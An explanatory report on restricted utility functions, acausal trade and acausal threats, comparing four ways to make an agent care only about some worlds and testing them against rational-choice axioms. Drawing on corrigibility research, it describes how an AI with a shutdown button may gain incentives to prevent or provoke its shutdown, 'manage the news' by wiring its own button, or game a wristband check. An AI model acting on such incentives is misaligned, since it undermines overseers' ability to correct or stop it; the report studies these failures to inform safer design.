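# Caring only about some counterfactual worlds: coherence, acausal trade and acausal threats

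## The question and the concepts behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. It usually represents what the agent wants with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Some proposals use a narrower function, under which the agent cares how things go only if a certain condition holds. An example is *Stop button*, a design for an AI system that lets people switch it off, in which the system's ordinary goals count only if nobody tries to press the button.

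This report asks whether an agent can care only about the worlds where some condition holds, and whether it still does so if the values it starts from also concern the other worlds. For example, someone who thinks that there should be no torture anywhere may mean to include worlds that never come about. If an agent judges the worlds it cares about by such values, what happens in the other worlds may still matter to it. The answer matters in practice if agents in different worlds can reason about one another, because each might then help or harm something the other cares about.

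### Worlds, events and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* begins with a woman, Anne, at her desk. Her room is part of a house, the house is part of a city, and so on, up to the actual world, which includes everything. Things might have gone differently. For example, Anne's husband, who is on the phone in the next room, might have been out. Each complete way things could be is a possible world. A complete way includes what the agent does, so a world where Anne goes for a walk is different from one where she stays at her desk, even if the two are otherwise alike.

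An event is a set of worlds. For example, "it rains this afternoon" is the set of all worlds in which it rains this afternoon. This report uses f for the event that must hold in a world for that world to count in the agent's utility. Worlds where f fails are called excluded worlds, or not-f worlds.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If Anne had taken her umbrella, she would have stayed dry." On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such a claim is true when its second half is true in the nearest world where its first half is true. Some counterfactuals may be neither definitely true nor definitely false. If Anne turns down a bet on a coin toss and nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Writers also use "counterfactual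 world" more loosely to mean any world other than the actual one. *Stop button* uses a more specific sense, which involves setting one variable in a model of the world by hand (whether a human wants to press the button), holding it there, and running the model. So "nobody tries to press the button" could refer to the worlds in which people happen not to try, or to what the model produces when someone has fixed the variable. These can differ a good deal, because people who happen not to press a button usually have reasons not to.

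The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 to her, staying dry with free hands is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 8 and 2, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would give 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes a choice, so the position of zero is arbitrary. Giving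 a world a utility of zero is therefore not enough to make an agent ignore it, because an agent whose alternatives are all negative will steer towards that world.

Write V for the original utility function, before any restriction, and V(w) for the score it gives to world w. The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(w if a) × V(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds and P(w if a) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent does a. Write V_f for a restricted utility function, which someone constructs from V with the aim that only f-worlds should matter. There are several ways to construct one. The simplest is to keep V's scores in the f-worlds and give all the excluded worlds one and the same score. Suppose the walker, with the second set of numbers, cares only about the worlds where it rains, and scores every dry world at 0:

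| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility under V | Expected utility under V_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The restriction reverses her choice. Scoring the excluded worlds at any other number instead of 0 would give the same result, because she can't influence the weather and the number adds the same amount to both rows. The score matters when an agent can affect whether f holds, because it then gives the agent a reason to bring f about or to prevent it.

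The walker still believes that there is a 0.4 chance of a dry day, but she does not care what happens on one. The theory treats belief and preference separately. The probabilities usually measure how confident she is, and the utilities measure what she prefers. But a second walker, who cares about every kind of weather and is certain that it will rain, also compares 4 with 2 and takes the umbrella. An observer who saw only what they carried could not tell which walker was indifferent to dry days and which was certain of rain.

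### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret P(w if a), the probability of world w if an agent takes action a. The interpretation an agent uses determines whether it will deal with parties it can never causally affect.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it can bring about. A student who will either pass or fail an exam might argue that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and so not study. This ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated players each do better by acting uncooperatively, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Suppose the players are psychological twins and know it. If one cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other does too, but it does not cause the other to do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia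 of Philosophy explains, the causal theorist therefore recommends acting uncooperatively even against a twin.

An evidential agent asks instead what it should expect if it learned that it had performed the act. Newcomb's problem shows the difference. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open box containing 1,000 dollars. Suppose that she is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is measured in dollars. Taking one box then has an evidential expected value of 900,000, and taking both has 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. The causal agent takes both, because the million is already either in the closed box or not, and in either case taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars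 more.

An updateless agent picks the policy, a plan for what to do on each observation it might make, that is best by the beliefs it held before observing anything. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which includes counterfactual mugging as an example. An agent starts with 100 dollars, and a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads the predictor asks for the 100 dollars; on tails it pays out 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor never errs, paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and 10,100 dollars on tails, an average of 5,050, while refusing leaves it with 100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays, even after it has seen the coin land heads. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents normally refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value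 of agreeing if asked beforehand. Later arguments depend on the fact that an updateless agent still counts worlds its observations have ruled out, such as the tails-worlds after the coin has landed heads.

Dai also allowed for preferences that cannot be divided world by world. If what an agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in the others, a probability for each world and a utility for what happens in it are enough to describe the agent's preferences. Otherwise, the utility function has to score the whole list of worlds together.

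### Trade and threats without contact

In acausal trade, two parties have no causal contact, so they cannot even exchange messages, but each benefits the other because it expects the other to reason the same way. Douglas Hofstadter's concept of superrationality is a precursor. In one of his games, twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and a player who asks gets the money only if no one else does. A player who assumes that the other nineteen reason as he does will ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives the group about a 38 per cent chance of producing a winner. Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki*, points out that acausal trade goes further, because the traders need not resemble each other or share any goals, and may be unsure that the other exists.

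Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* offers the barest model. Agents sit in separate rooms and act only there. They never interact, and each can accept a loss by its own lights in order to produce something that an agent in another room values. Suppose that helping costs an agent c, and that help from a partner would be worth b to it. The partner exists with probability p. If it exists, it helps with probability q given that the agent helps, and with probability r given that the agent does not. Helping pays when

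p × (q − r) × b > c.

With p = 0.5, q = 0.9, r = 0.1, b = 5 and c = 1, the left side is 2 and the trade is worth making.

Each term on the left corresponds to a requirement of acausal trade. The agent needs a model of the other party that is good enough to estimate p and to know what the other party would like. Its decisions must be correlated or predictable, so that q is larger than r. A causal agent holds the partner's conduct fixed, so it sets q equal to r and never trades. The agent's values must also extend to the places that the partner controls, because otherwise b is zero and the partner has nothing to offer. Fox argues that people often meet this last requirement, since they care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries and wish that long-dead people had not suffered. People also worry about the reported destruction of an artefact that, according to other reports, never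 existed.

Armstrong's rooms could all be parts of one world, but Fox's own toy example puts the parties in different possible worlds. One agent values time and the other values space, and neither knows beforehand which of the two it will have in plenty. An agent that values time but has much space and little time can do little for its own goal and a lot for the other's. Judged by their prior beliefs, both agents may benefit from being the kind of agent that does so. An agent may thus do a favour in one world in return for one in a world that its observations have already ruled out. For an agent with a restricted utility function, it matters whether that second world is an f-world.

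Threats have the same structure, with harm in place of help. LessWrong first describes an ordinary case in which Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off, so a causal agent in her place would let the matter go, and Bob, foreseeing this, would steal. An updateless Alice compares policies. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and a further 30 from taking revenge, and Bob steals with probability 0.5 if she is forgiving but only 0.05 if she is vengeful. Her average loss is then 5 if she is forgiving and 2 if she is vengeful, so she does better as the sort of person who follows through.

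An acausal threat is a policy of harming what another party values unless that party complies, where the target infers the policy without receiving a message. The target must therefore model the threatener closely enough to work out that the policy exists. Otherwise it has no reason to comply, and the threatener gains nothing from the policy. The threatener must predict whether the target complies, and must be committed firmly enough for the target to take the policy seriously. Better prediction does not obviously favour either side. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the other's commitments and has to adapt to them. Finally, the threat gives the target no reason to comply if the harm would occur only in worlds the target does not care about.

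### Three questions about one preference

Arguments about restricted utility functions often conflate questions that have different answers. Suppose a mother leaves money with a trustee and asks him to look after her son's interests if the son goes to university. The trustee takes this literally and comes to care only about the worlds in which the son enrols.

His preferences may well satisfy the axioms of rational choice, such as the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how an agent's attitudes fit together but not whether its desires are appropriate. In this report, "coherent" means only that preferences satisfy a stated set of axioms, so the same preferences can be coherent under one set and incoherent under another.

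The trustee's preferences could satisfy every axiom and still lead him to do things the mother probably did not want. He might let her son go hungry if the boy never enrols, or bribe him into enrolling if he ranks the worlds where the boy enrols above the rest.

Whether such preferences are wise to have is a separate question, and they could be unwise even if the mother had meant every word. A dealer might offer the trustee one penny if the son enrols, in exchange for the whole fund if he does not. The trustee would accept, because he gains a penny in the worlds he cares about and gives up nothing in them. How much this matters depends on how likely the son is to enrol and whether such dealers exist, neither of which an axiom can settle.

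The worry about torture in excluded worlds is primarily about what the designer meant. An agent whose V_f gives weight to such torture may be coherent, but its designer has failed to specify an agent that cares only about the f-worlds.

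## Four ways to make a utility function count only some worlds

Caring only about the worlds in which the son enrols does not settle what the trustee should do, because almost anything he does might also lead to a world in which the son stays at home. A formula can give all the stay-at-home worlds the same fixed score, leave them out and average over the rest, have the trustee plan as though someone had intervened to enrol the son, or assign the excluded worlds no score at all.

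Suppose the trustee has two options. Act A is to pay for a tutor. The son then enrols with probability 0.5, and the outcome is worth V = 10 if he does. Act B is to leave the fund alone. The son then enrols with probability only 0.1, but the outcome is worth V = 12 if he does, because there is more money for him. Let f be the event that the son enrols. P(f if a) is the probability of f if the agent does a, and E[V | f, a] is the average of V over the f-worlds that a might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

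### A constant score for the excluded worlds

The walker's V_f gave every dry world a score of 0. With any number c in place of that 0, the formula is

V_f(w) = V(w) if f holds in w, and c if it does not.

The expected utility of an act is then

EU(a) = P(f if a) × E[V | f, a] + (1 − P(f if a)) × c.

The trustee's choice depends on c:

| | Act A (tutor) | Act B (no tutor) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
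| c = 0 | 5 | 1.2 | A |
| c = 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.75 | either |
| c = 20 | 15 | 19.2 | B |

Rearranging the formula as c + P(f if a) × (E[V | f, a] − c) makes it easier to see why. The term in brackets is what the agent gains from being in an f-world instead of an excluded one. With c = 0 it is positive for both acts, so the trustee wants his ward at university and will give up 2 units of V to make that more likely. With c = 20 it is negative for both, so the trustee would rather the boy didn't enrol and might hide the application forms.

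Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a general version of this for an AI system with a shutdown button. The system's ordinary goals count if nobody presses the button, and it gets a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. So f is the event that nobody presses the button, and the payoff is c. Consider an act that raises the probability of f by δ, at a cost of χ in V, compared with an alternative under which f has probability p. Their proof implies that the agent prefers the costly act whenever c is below

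(V on f under the costly act) − p × χ / δ.

For the tutor this is 10 − 0.1 × 2 / 0.4 = 9.5, as in the table. The system has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if the payoff is too low, and a reason to get it pressed if the payoff is too high. In the second case, if the system can't reach the button itself, it may do something harmful so that people will press it.

This can happen without anyone writing down a constant. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sell drinks. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without, so it does best to refuse customers without wristbands and get 0. That 0 serves as the constant c. Half of the customers are adults, and looks are a correct guide to age two times in three.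 Staff check one customer in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if they find that it made a mistake. On average, it would get about 0.50 per customer by giving wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 by giving them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

None of this happens if the agent cannot influence f, because c then adds the same amount to every option, as with the walker and the weather. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if the agent's policy makes no difference to its probability at any stage. They prove that for an unriggable event, the agent makes the same choices whatever the value of c, and that an agent that believed the excluded worlds to be impossible would make those choices too.

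If the agent has some influence, a designer has to pick c carefully. If the designer added 100 to V throughout and left c at 20, V would still represent the same preferences, but the trustee would switch from B to A, because A would score 65 and B 29.2. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c equal to the highest V that the agent can reach in the f-worlds. For the trustee that is 12, which gives A a score of 11 and B a score of 12. He then takes B and has no reason to interfere with the boy's plans. But this works only while the highest V he can reach in the f-worlds stays at 12. If the fund's investments do well and enrolment becomes worth 30, he again has a reason to push the boy into university, and if they do badly, he has a reason to keep him out.

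### Conditioning on f

Instead of looking for the right constant, a designer can leave the excluded worlds out of the average altogether. An act's score is then the conditional expectation

E[V | f, a] = (sum over the f-worlds of P(w if a) × V(w)) / P(f if a).

Dividing by P(f if a) scales up the probabilities of the f-worlds so that they add to one. Act A scores 10 and act B scores 12, so the trustee leaves the fund alone. He would do the same even if the boy's chance of enrolling without a tutor were one in a million, because the formula compares only how well things go if the boy enrols.

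This is the constant form with a different number for each act. Suppose the excluded worlds that act a leads to all get the score E[V | f, a], which is what the agent expects from the same act in the f-worlds. The expected utility of a is then

P(f if a) × E[V | f, a] + (1 − P(f if a)) × E[V | f, a] = E[V | f, a].

For act A this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and for act B it is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 12 = 12. A world includes what the agent does in it, so V_f can give different scores to the excluded worlds of different acts. But these scores depend on the agent's probabilities. If the trustee changes his mind about how well the boy would do at university, the score of a world in which the boy never goes there also changes. Utility functions don't usually depend on probabilities in this way, and the dependence matters when checking the axioms.

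*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, which explains the results of Soares and colleagues in plain language, gives a casino version. A gambler may divide 100 dollars between a red box and a blue box. The attendant will toss a coin to decide which box the gambler gets, but first the attendant changes the amount in the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should put all the money in the red box. He then gets 100 dollars however the coin lands, so the odds don't matter to him, and he has no reason to care what he put in the blue box.

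Soares and colleagues use the same device, but they also want the agent to shut down once someone has pressed the button. So in the excluded worlds they use a second utility function, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expects from the second function and adds the utility it expects from its ordinary goals if nobody presses the button. Because the correction depends only on what the agent did before the press, the agent still ranks its remaining actions by the second function afterwards, and shuts down. Before the press, it acts just like an agent that is certain nobody will press the button.

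The correction also has to change as the agent learns more. In another of the casino games, a blue box holds 100 dollars if a covered coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. The gambler gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, which gets him a red box holding 50 dollars instead. At first he is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. When the attendant uncovers the coin and it shows tails, he wants someone to press it. If it had shown heads, he would have wanted to stop them.

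Even an up-to-date correction leaves a more serious problem. Conditioning makes the agent ignore how likely f is, but the agent still cares which worlds f contains. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score conditional on the button staying unpressed is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it moves the tails worlds out of f, so they no longer count against building it. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase David Lewis used against evidential decision theory. With a constant score of c = 0 for worlds outside f, the agent would gain nothing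 by building the arm, since its expected score would still be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to take wild gambles. The trustee could spend the whole fund on lottery tickets and arrange for the university to reject the boy unless one of them wins. In every world where the boy enrolled he would be rich, so this would be an excellent plan by the trustee's lights. (There is also a technical gap. If an act makes f impossible, the formula divides by zero, and the designer needs a separate rule for such acts.)

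### Imposing f by intervention

A third approach is to ask how well an act would go if something set f to true from outside:

E[V | do(f), a] = sum over worlds of P(w if do(f) and a) × V(w).

The notation do(f) stands for setting f by hand, as *Stop button* does, while everything that f doesn't affect stays as it was. Conditioning on f is a different way of supposing it. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory as one about how to suppose that the agent takes an option. The same question arises for f, and a designer can answer it differently for f than for the agent's acts. An agent that treats its own acts causally may still condition on f.

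Suppose a supplier must decide in the evening what to deliver to a kiosk for the next day, and cares only about days when the kiosk is open. The keeper opens it if and only if the sun shines, which it does with probability 0.5. Ice cream (X) is worth 10 in sun and 0 in rain. Bread (Y) is worth 6 in either weather.

| | Sun (0.5) | Rain (0.5) | Conditioning on f | Imposing f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
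| X (ice cream) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Y (bread) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the supplier learned that the kiosk would be open, he could infer that the sun would shine, so conditioning favours ice cream. But if someone forced the kiosk open, it would still rain half the time, so intervention favours bread. The constant form agrees with conditioning here, because the supplier can't influence whether the kiosk opens. X scores 5 + 0.5c and Y scores 3 + 0.5c.

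If the supplier cares only about days when the kiosk is open, as he said, he should probably send the ice cream, because it is worth more on every day the kiosk opens. The agent that imposes f gives half its weight to rainy days with an open kiosk, which never occur.

Intervention, by contrast, removes the incentive to manage the news. In the coin example, it fixes the button as unpressed whether or not there is an arm, and the coin still lands tails half the time. Watching and building the arm both score 5, so the agent won't build the arm if there is any penalty for building it. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but they leave the details to later work.

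For the trustee, imposing enrolment gives the same 10 and 12 as conditioning on it, but only if the usual causes of enrolment don't affect the outcome in any other way. They may well do so, because in most worlds where the boy enrols of his own accord, he likes studying. If the model simply places him at university, he may be miserable and leave after a term, which would lower both numbers.

An agent that imposes f may also disregard evidence it has observed. The discussion under the LessWrong post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives an example in which an AI sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards someone presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. Paperclips have value only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. The agent imposes each state of the button in turn and weights the two results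 by how often each state actually occurs. Suppose a useful paperclip is worth 3 and a useful staple 2. The sensible policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which averages 2.5. But once the agent imposes the button's state, the coin carries no information about it. By the agent's calculation, following the coin scores 1.25 and always making paperclips scores 1.5, so it always makes paperclips and actually averages 1.5.

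Whoever writes such a function needs a causal model and has to decide what stays fixed when f changes. On the standard account that Kment describes, the nearest worlds where an event goes differently match the actual world until just before the event, then diverge, if necessary through a small violation of natural law. The nearest world where the kiosk is open on a rainy day would then be one where its keeper had an odd change of mind. Other philosophers hold that the nearest worlds obey the actual laws throughout, so the past must also differ a little. The two accounts could give different answers about what else would be different that day.

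To get some of the benefit of intervention without setting f itself, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards". The robot can't influence whether this is true, because it depends only on the customer's age. Always checking would be a poor plan, with an expected reward of −1, but this does no harm because the robot never has to carry it out. With the new condition, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. However, the people in charge can't control the robot by giving or withholding actual wristbands, because the new condition doesn't depend on them.

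Another way is to use chance. Staff check one customer in a hundred at random, and Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drinks reward count only for those customers, whose identity cards determine whether it is positive or negative. The robot again serves only people it takes to be adults. Similarly, if a random draw opened the kiosk on a few days a year whatever the weather, and the supplier conditioned on its being one of those days, he would again score ice cream at 5 and bread at 6. Conditioning on an event caused only by chance gives the same answer as intervening. But the agent then cares about a small and unusual set of worlds, and will sacrifice a lot in other worlds for small gains in those.

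### Leaving the excluded worlds without a score

The remaining possibility is to say nothing about the excluded worlds:

V_f(w) = V(w) if f holds in w, and V_f(w) is undefined if it does not.

Neither of the trustee's acts then has an expected utility, since part of each average is missing. He can still compare some acts. One natural rule ranks an act above another if it would score higher whatever single number filled the gap. If that number is c, the score of A minus the score of B is

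(0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 12) + (0.9 − 0.5) × (−c) = 3.8 − 0.4c,

which is positive below c = 9.5 and negative above it. So he has no preference between A and B. The c term drops out only when two acts give f the same probability, and under this rule these are the only acts he can rank. For example, he prefers a cheaper tutor who is just as good, and whose fee leaves an outcome worth 11, to the tutor in act A.

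Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the trustee were indifferent between A and B, the trustee would prefer tutoring after switching to the cheaper tutor. But under this rule, the cheaper tutor and B are also unranked, because the cheaper tutor is better if c is below 10.75 and worse if c is above. An agent like this gives up the axiom that any two options are comparable. The next section discusses whether this causes problems for the agent.

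The rule uses the same number, c, for all the excluded worlds. If each excluded world could have its own number, the agent couldn't rank any two acts that left f uncertain, because two different acts never lead to exactly the same world. A designer can also allow only some values of c. If c has to lie between 0 and 5, for instance, A beats B for every allowed value, and the trustee hires the tutor. The narrower the range, the more the agent behaves like one with a constant score, including in its tendency to steer towards f or away from it.

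Leaving some prospects unranked is appealing because of a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans ahead, an agent that prefers some prospect in which its shutdown button stays unpressed to one in which someone presses it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two kinds of prospect. Thorstad discusses similar agents, which compare only histories of equal length and so do not rank early shutdown against late shutdown. He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

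The trustee still has to act, so he needs a rule from outside V_f, such as tossing a coin or leaving things as they are unless he has a reason to change them. But if the rule is "use V when in doubt", he still cares about the excluded worlds.

### Choosing a form

A designer might start by asking whether the agent can influence f. If every available act gives f the same probability, a constant score, conditioning and the rule for undefined scores all lead to the same choices, and a constant is the easiest to write down. Intervention may still lead to different choices, as it did for the kiosk, because f can be evidence about something else that matters. If the agent can influence f, the designer's choice of method depends largely on which method's failure would do the least damage.

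| Form | What the agent wants to do about f | What the designer must specify, besides f and V | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score c | Make f more likely if V on f is above c, and less likely if it is below | The value of c, on the same scale as V | The agent pays to bring f about or to prevent it |
| Conditioning on f | Nothing about how likely f is, but it wants f to fail whenever things go badly | Probabilities within f for each act, and a rule for acts that make f impossible | The agent manages the news and takes wild gambles |
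| Imposing f | Nothing, because its model has already settled f | A causal model, including what stays fixed when f changes | The agent plans for worlds that hardly ever occur, and disregards evidence about what causes f |
| No score outside f | It has no preference between acts that give f different probabilities | A rule for choosing between unranked acts | V_f gives no guidance in many ordinary choices |

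## Checking the function against the axioms of rational preference

Most decision theorists test preferences against one of two sets of axioms, and the four forms of V_f fare differently under them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms, from the 1940s, cover choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's, from 1954, cover choices in which the agent must supply the probabilities itself.

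### Two sets of axioms

A lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. Here the outcomes are worlds. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, review the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
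- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

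In Savage's framework, an act gives an outcome in each possible state of the world. His central axiom is the sure-thing principle. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) quotes an early wording, which says that a person does not prefer one act to another if they would not prefer it in both cases, knowing that an event had occurred and knowing that it had not. So if the supplier would not choose ice cream over bread after learning that the kiosk will open, and would not do so after learning that it will stay shut, he should not choose ice cream over bread now.

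A closely related requirement is that an agent comparing two acts should ignore the states in which the acts have the same outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, call this "separability", and count von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence as another version of it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the general idea with someone choosing a flat by size, location and rent. Her preferences are strongly separable if her ranking of two flats never depends on the features they share. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, if at least three features matter and some technical conditions hold, she can score flats by adding up a number for each feature exactly when her preferences are complete, transitive and strongly separable. Expected utility likewise adds up a number for each state.

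Savage also assumed that the agent's choice does not change the state, as *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) spells out. That assumption matters here because the trustee can influence whether the son enrols.

### Testing the four forms

If V_f gives every excluded world the same score, the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because every world has a score and the agent ranks lotteries by their expected score. The axioms allow many worlds to have the same score.

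Under Savage's axioms, the trustee might seem to be in trouble. With c = 0, he hires the tutor, although this gives 10 instead of 12 if the boy enrols and the same 0 if he doesn't. But "the boy enrols" is not a state in Savage's sense, because the tutor makes it more likely. Bradley and Stefánsson use a similar case to show how separability can fail when an act changes the probabilities of the states. The trustee needs states that he can't influence, such as whether the boy would enrol with a tutor and whether he would enrol without one. If the tutor never puts the boy off, there are three:

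| State | Probability | Tutor | No tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrols only with a tutor | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Enrols either way | 0.1 | 10 | 12 |
| Never enrols | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utilities are 5 and 1.2, as before, and the sure-thing principle holds.

Conditioning on f does break independence. Suppose lottery L1 makes f certain, with V = 5, while L2 gives f a probability of only 0.1, with V = 10 if f holds. The conditional scores are 5 and 10, so the agent prefers L2. Now let a fair coin decide between each of these and a third lottery, L3, in which f is certain and V = 0:

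| | Score alone | Score when mixed half and half with L3 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0) / 1 = 2.5 |
| L2 | 10 | (0.5 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.91 |

The agent now prefers the mixture with L1. L2 rarely leads to an f-world, so when the agent mixes it with L3, ten elevenths of the f-worlds come from L3 and are worth nothing. A constant score does not produce this reversal. If c = 0, L1 beats L2 by 5 to 1, and the mixture with L1 beats the mixture with L2 by 2.5 to 0.5.

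This violation can leave the agent worse off. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, suggest that for any incoherent decision rule it should be possible to construct a "money pump" or some other scenario with absurd recommendations. A money pump is a series of trades that the agent accepts and that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Suppose the agent has a contract that gives it L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. It will give up 0.1 units of V to replace L2 with L1, because 2.4 is better than 0.91. If the coin then lands tails, L3 no longer matters, and the agent will give up another 0.1 to get L2 back. In every world it cares about, it ends up with what the original contract would have given it, minus 0.1 after heads or 0.2 after tails. An updateless agent avoids this by deciding at the start to take L1 after tails, and doing so even though L2 would by then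 score higher.

Imposing f by intervention doesn't break independence in this way. If nothing that causes f also affects V, L2 scores 10 and its mixture with L3 scores 5, so L2 wins both times. But two acts can lead to the same worlds with the same probabilities and still get different scores. Suppose the boy either enrols and is content, or stays at home and is miserable, each with probability 0.5. Being content at university is worth 10, and being miserable there would be worth 0. If university is what makes him content, imposing enrolment scores 10. If he enrols because he is already content, it scores 5. The two cases are identical lotteries over what actually happens, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent would have to be indifferent between them. The intervening agent can satisfy the axioms only if its outcomes also include facts about what would have happened.

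Leaving the excluded worlds without a score violates completeness but none of the other axioms, since the agent has exactly the preferences that the expected-utility rankings for every possible c share. Such an agent can be exploited, but only if it also follows a careless rule for choosing between unranked options. The trustee, as before, prefers the cheaper tutor to the more expensive one and ranks neither against leaving the fund alone. If he accepts every swap between unranked options, a dealer can move him from the cheaper tutor to no tutor, and then to the more expensive one. He can avoid this by keeping what he has unless the alternative is better, or by refusing any option worse than one he has already given up.

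### Theories that allow conditioning

Some theories of choice are weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's and permit the ratio that conditioning uses. Weighted utility theory gives each outcome x a weight g(x) as well as a utility u(x), and scores a lottery by

(sum of p(x) × g(x) × u(x)) / (sum of p(x) × g(x)).

With a weight of 1 for f-worlds and 0 for the rest, this is the conditional expectation. The theory drops independence but keeps betweenness, a weaker requirement that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. The mixtures with L3 satisfy it, since 2.5 lies between 0 and 5, and 0.91 lies between 0 and 10. Standard versions of the theory require positive weights, so a weight of 0 is a limiting case. A designer could meet that requirement by giving the excluded worlds a very small positive weight, which would also avoid dividing by zero when an act makes f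 impossible.

The other theory is due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains it with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may get cramp, so the proposition's utility is the average of the utilities of swimming with cramp and swimming without it, weighted by their probabilities given that she has the swim. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theory has two axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Averaging requires that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. The agent combines each of them with a third proposition that is better or worse, and they are equally probable if it is indifferent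 between the two combinations. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition the agent uses.

Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent must rank gambles with any odds, including gambles that nobody could set up, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities they actually have. L1 and L3 make f certain, which perhaps nothing could do, so the violation of independence above may involve lotteries the agent will never face.

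The conditional score E[V | f, a] is the utility that Jeffrey's theory gives to the proposition "the agent does a, and f holds". The resulting ranking satisfies averaging and impartiality if it omits every proposition that rules out f. Jeffrey's theory already omits the impossible proposition, and Bradley and Stefánsson, who call this kind of utility desirability, note that it is undefined for propositions with zero probability. An agent that conditions on f therefore has the preferences of a Jeffrey agent that is certain of f.

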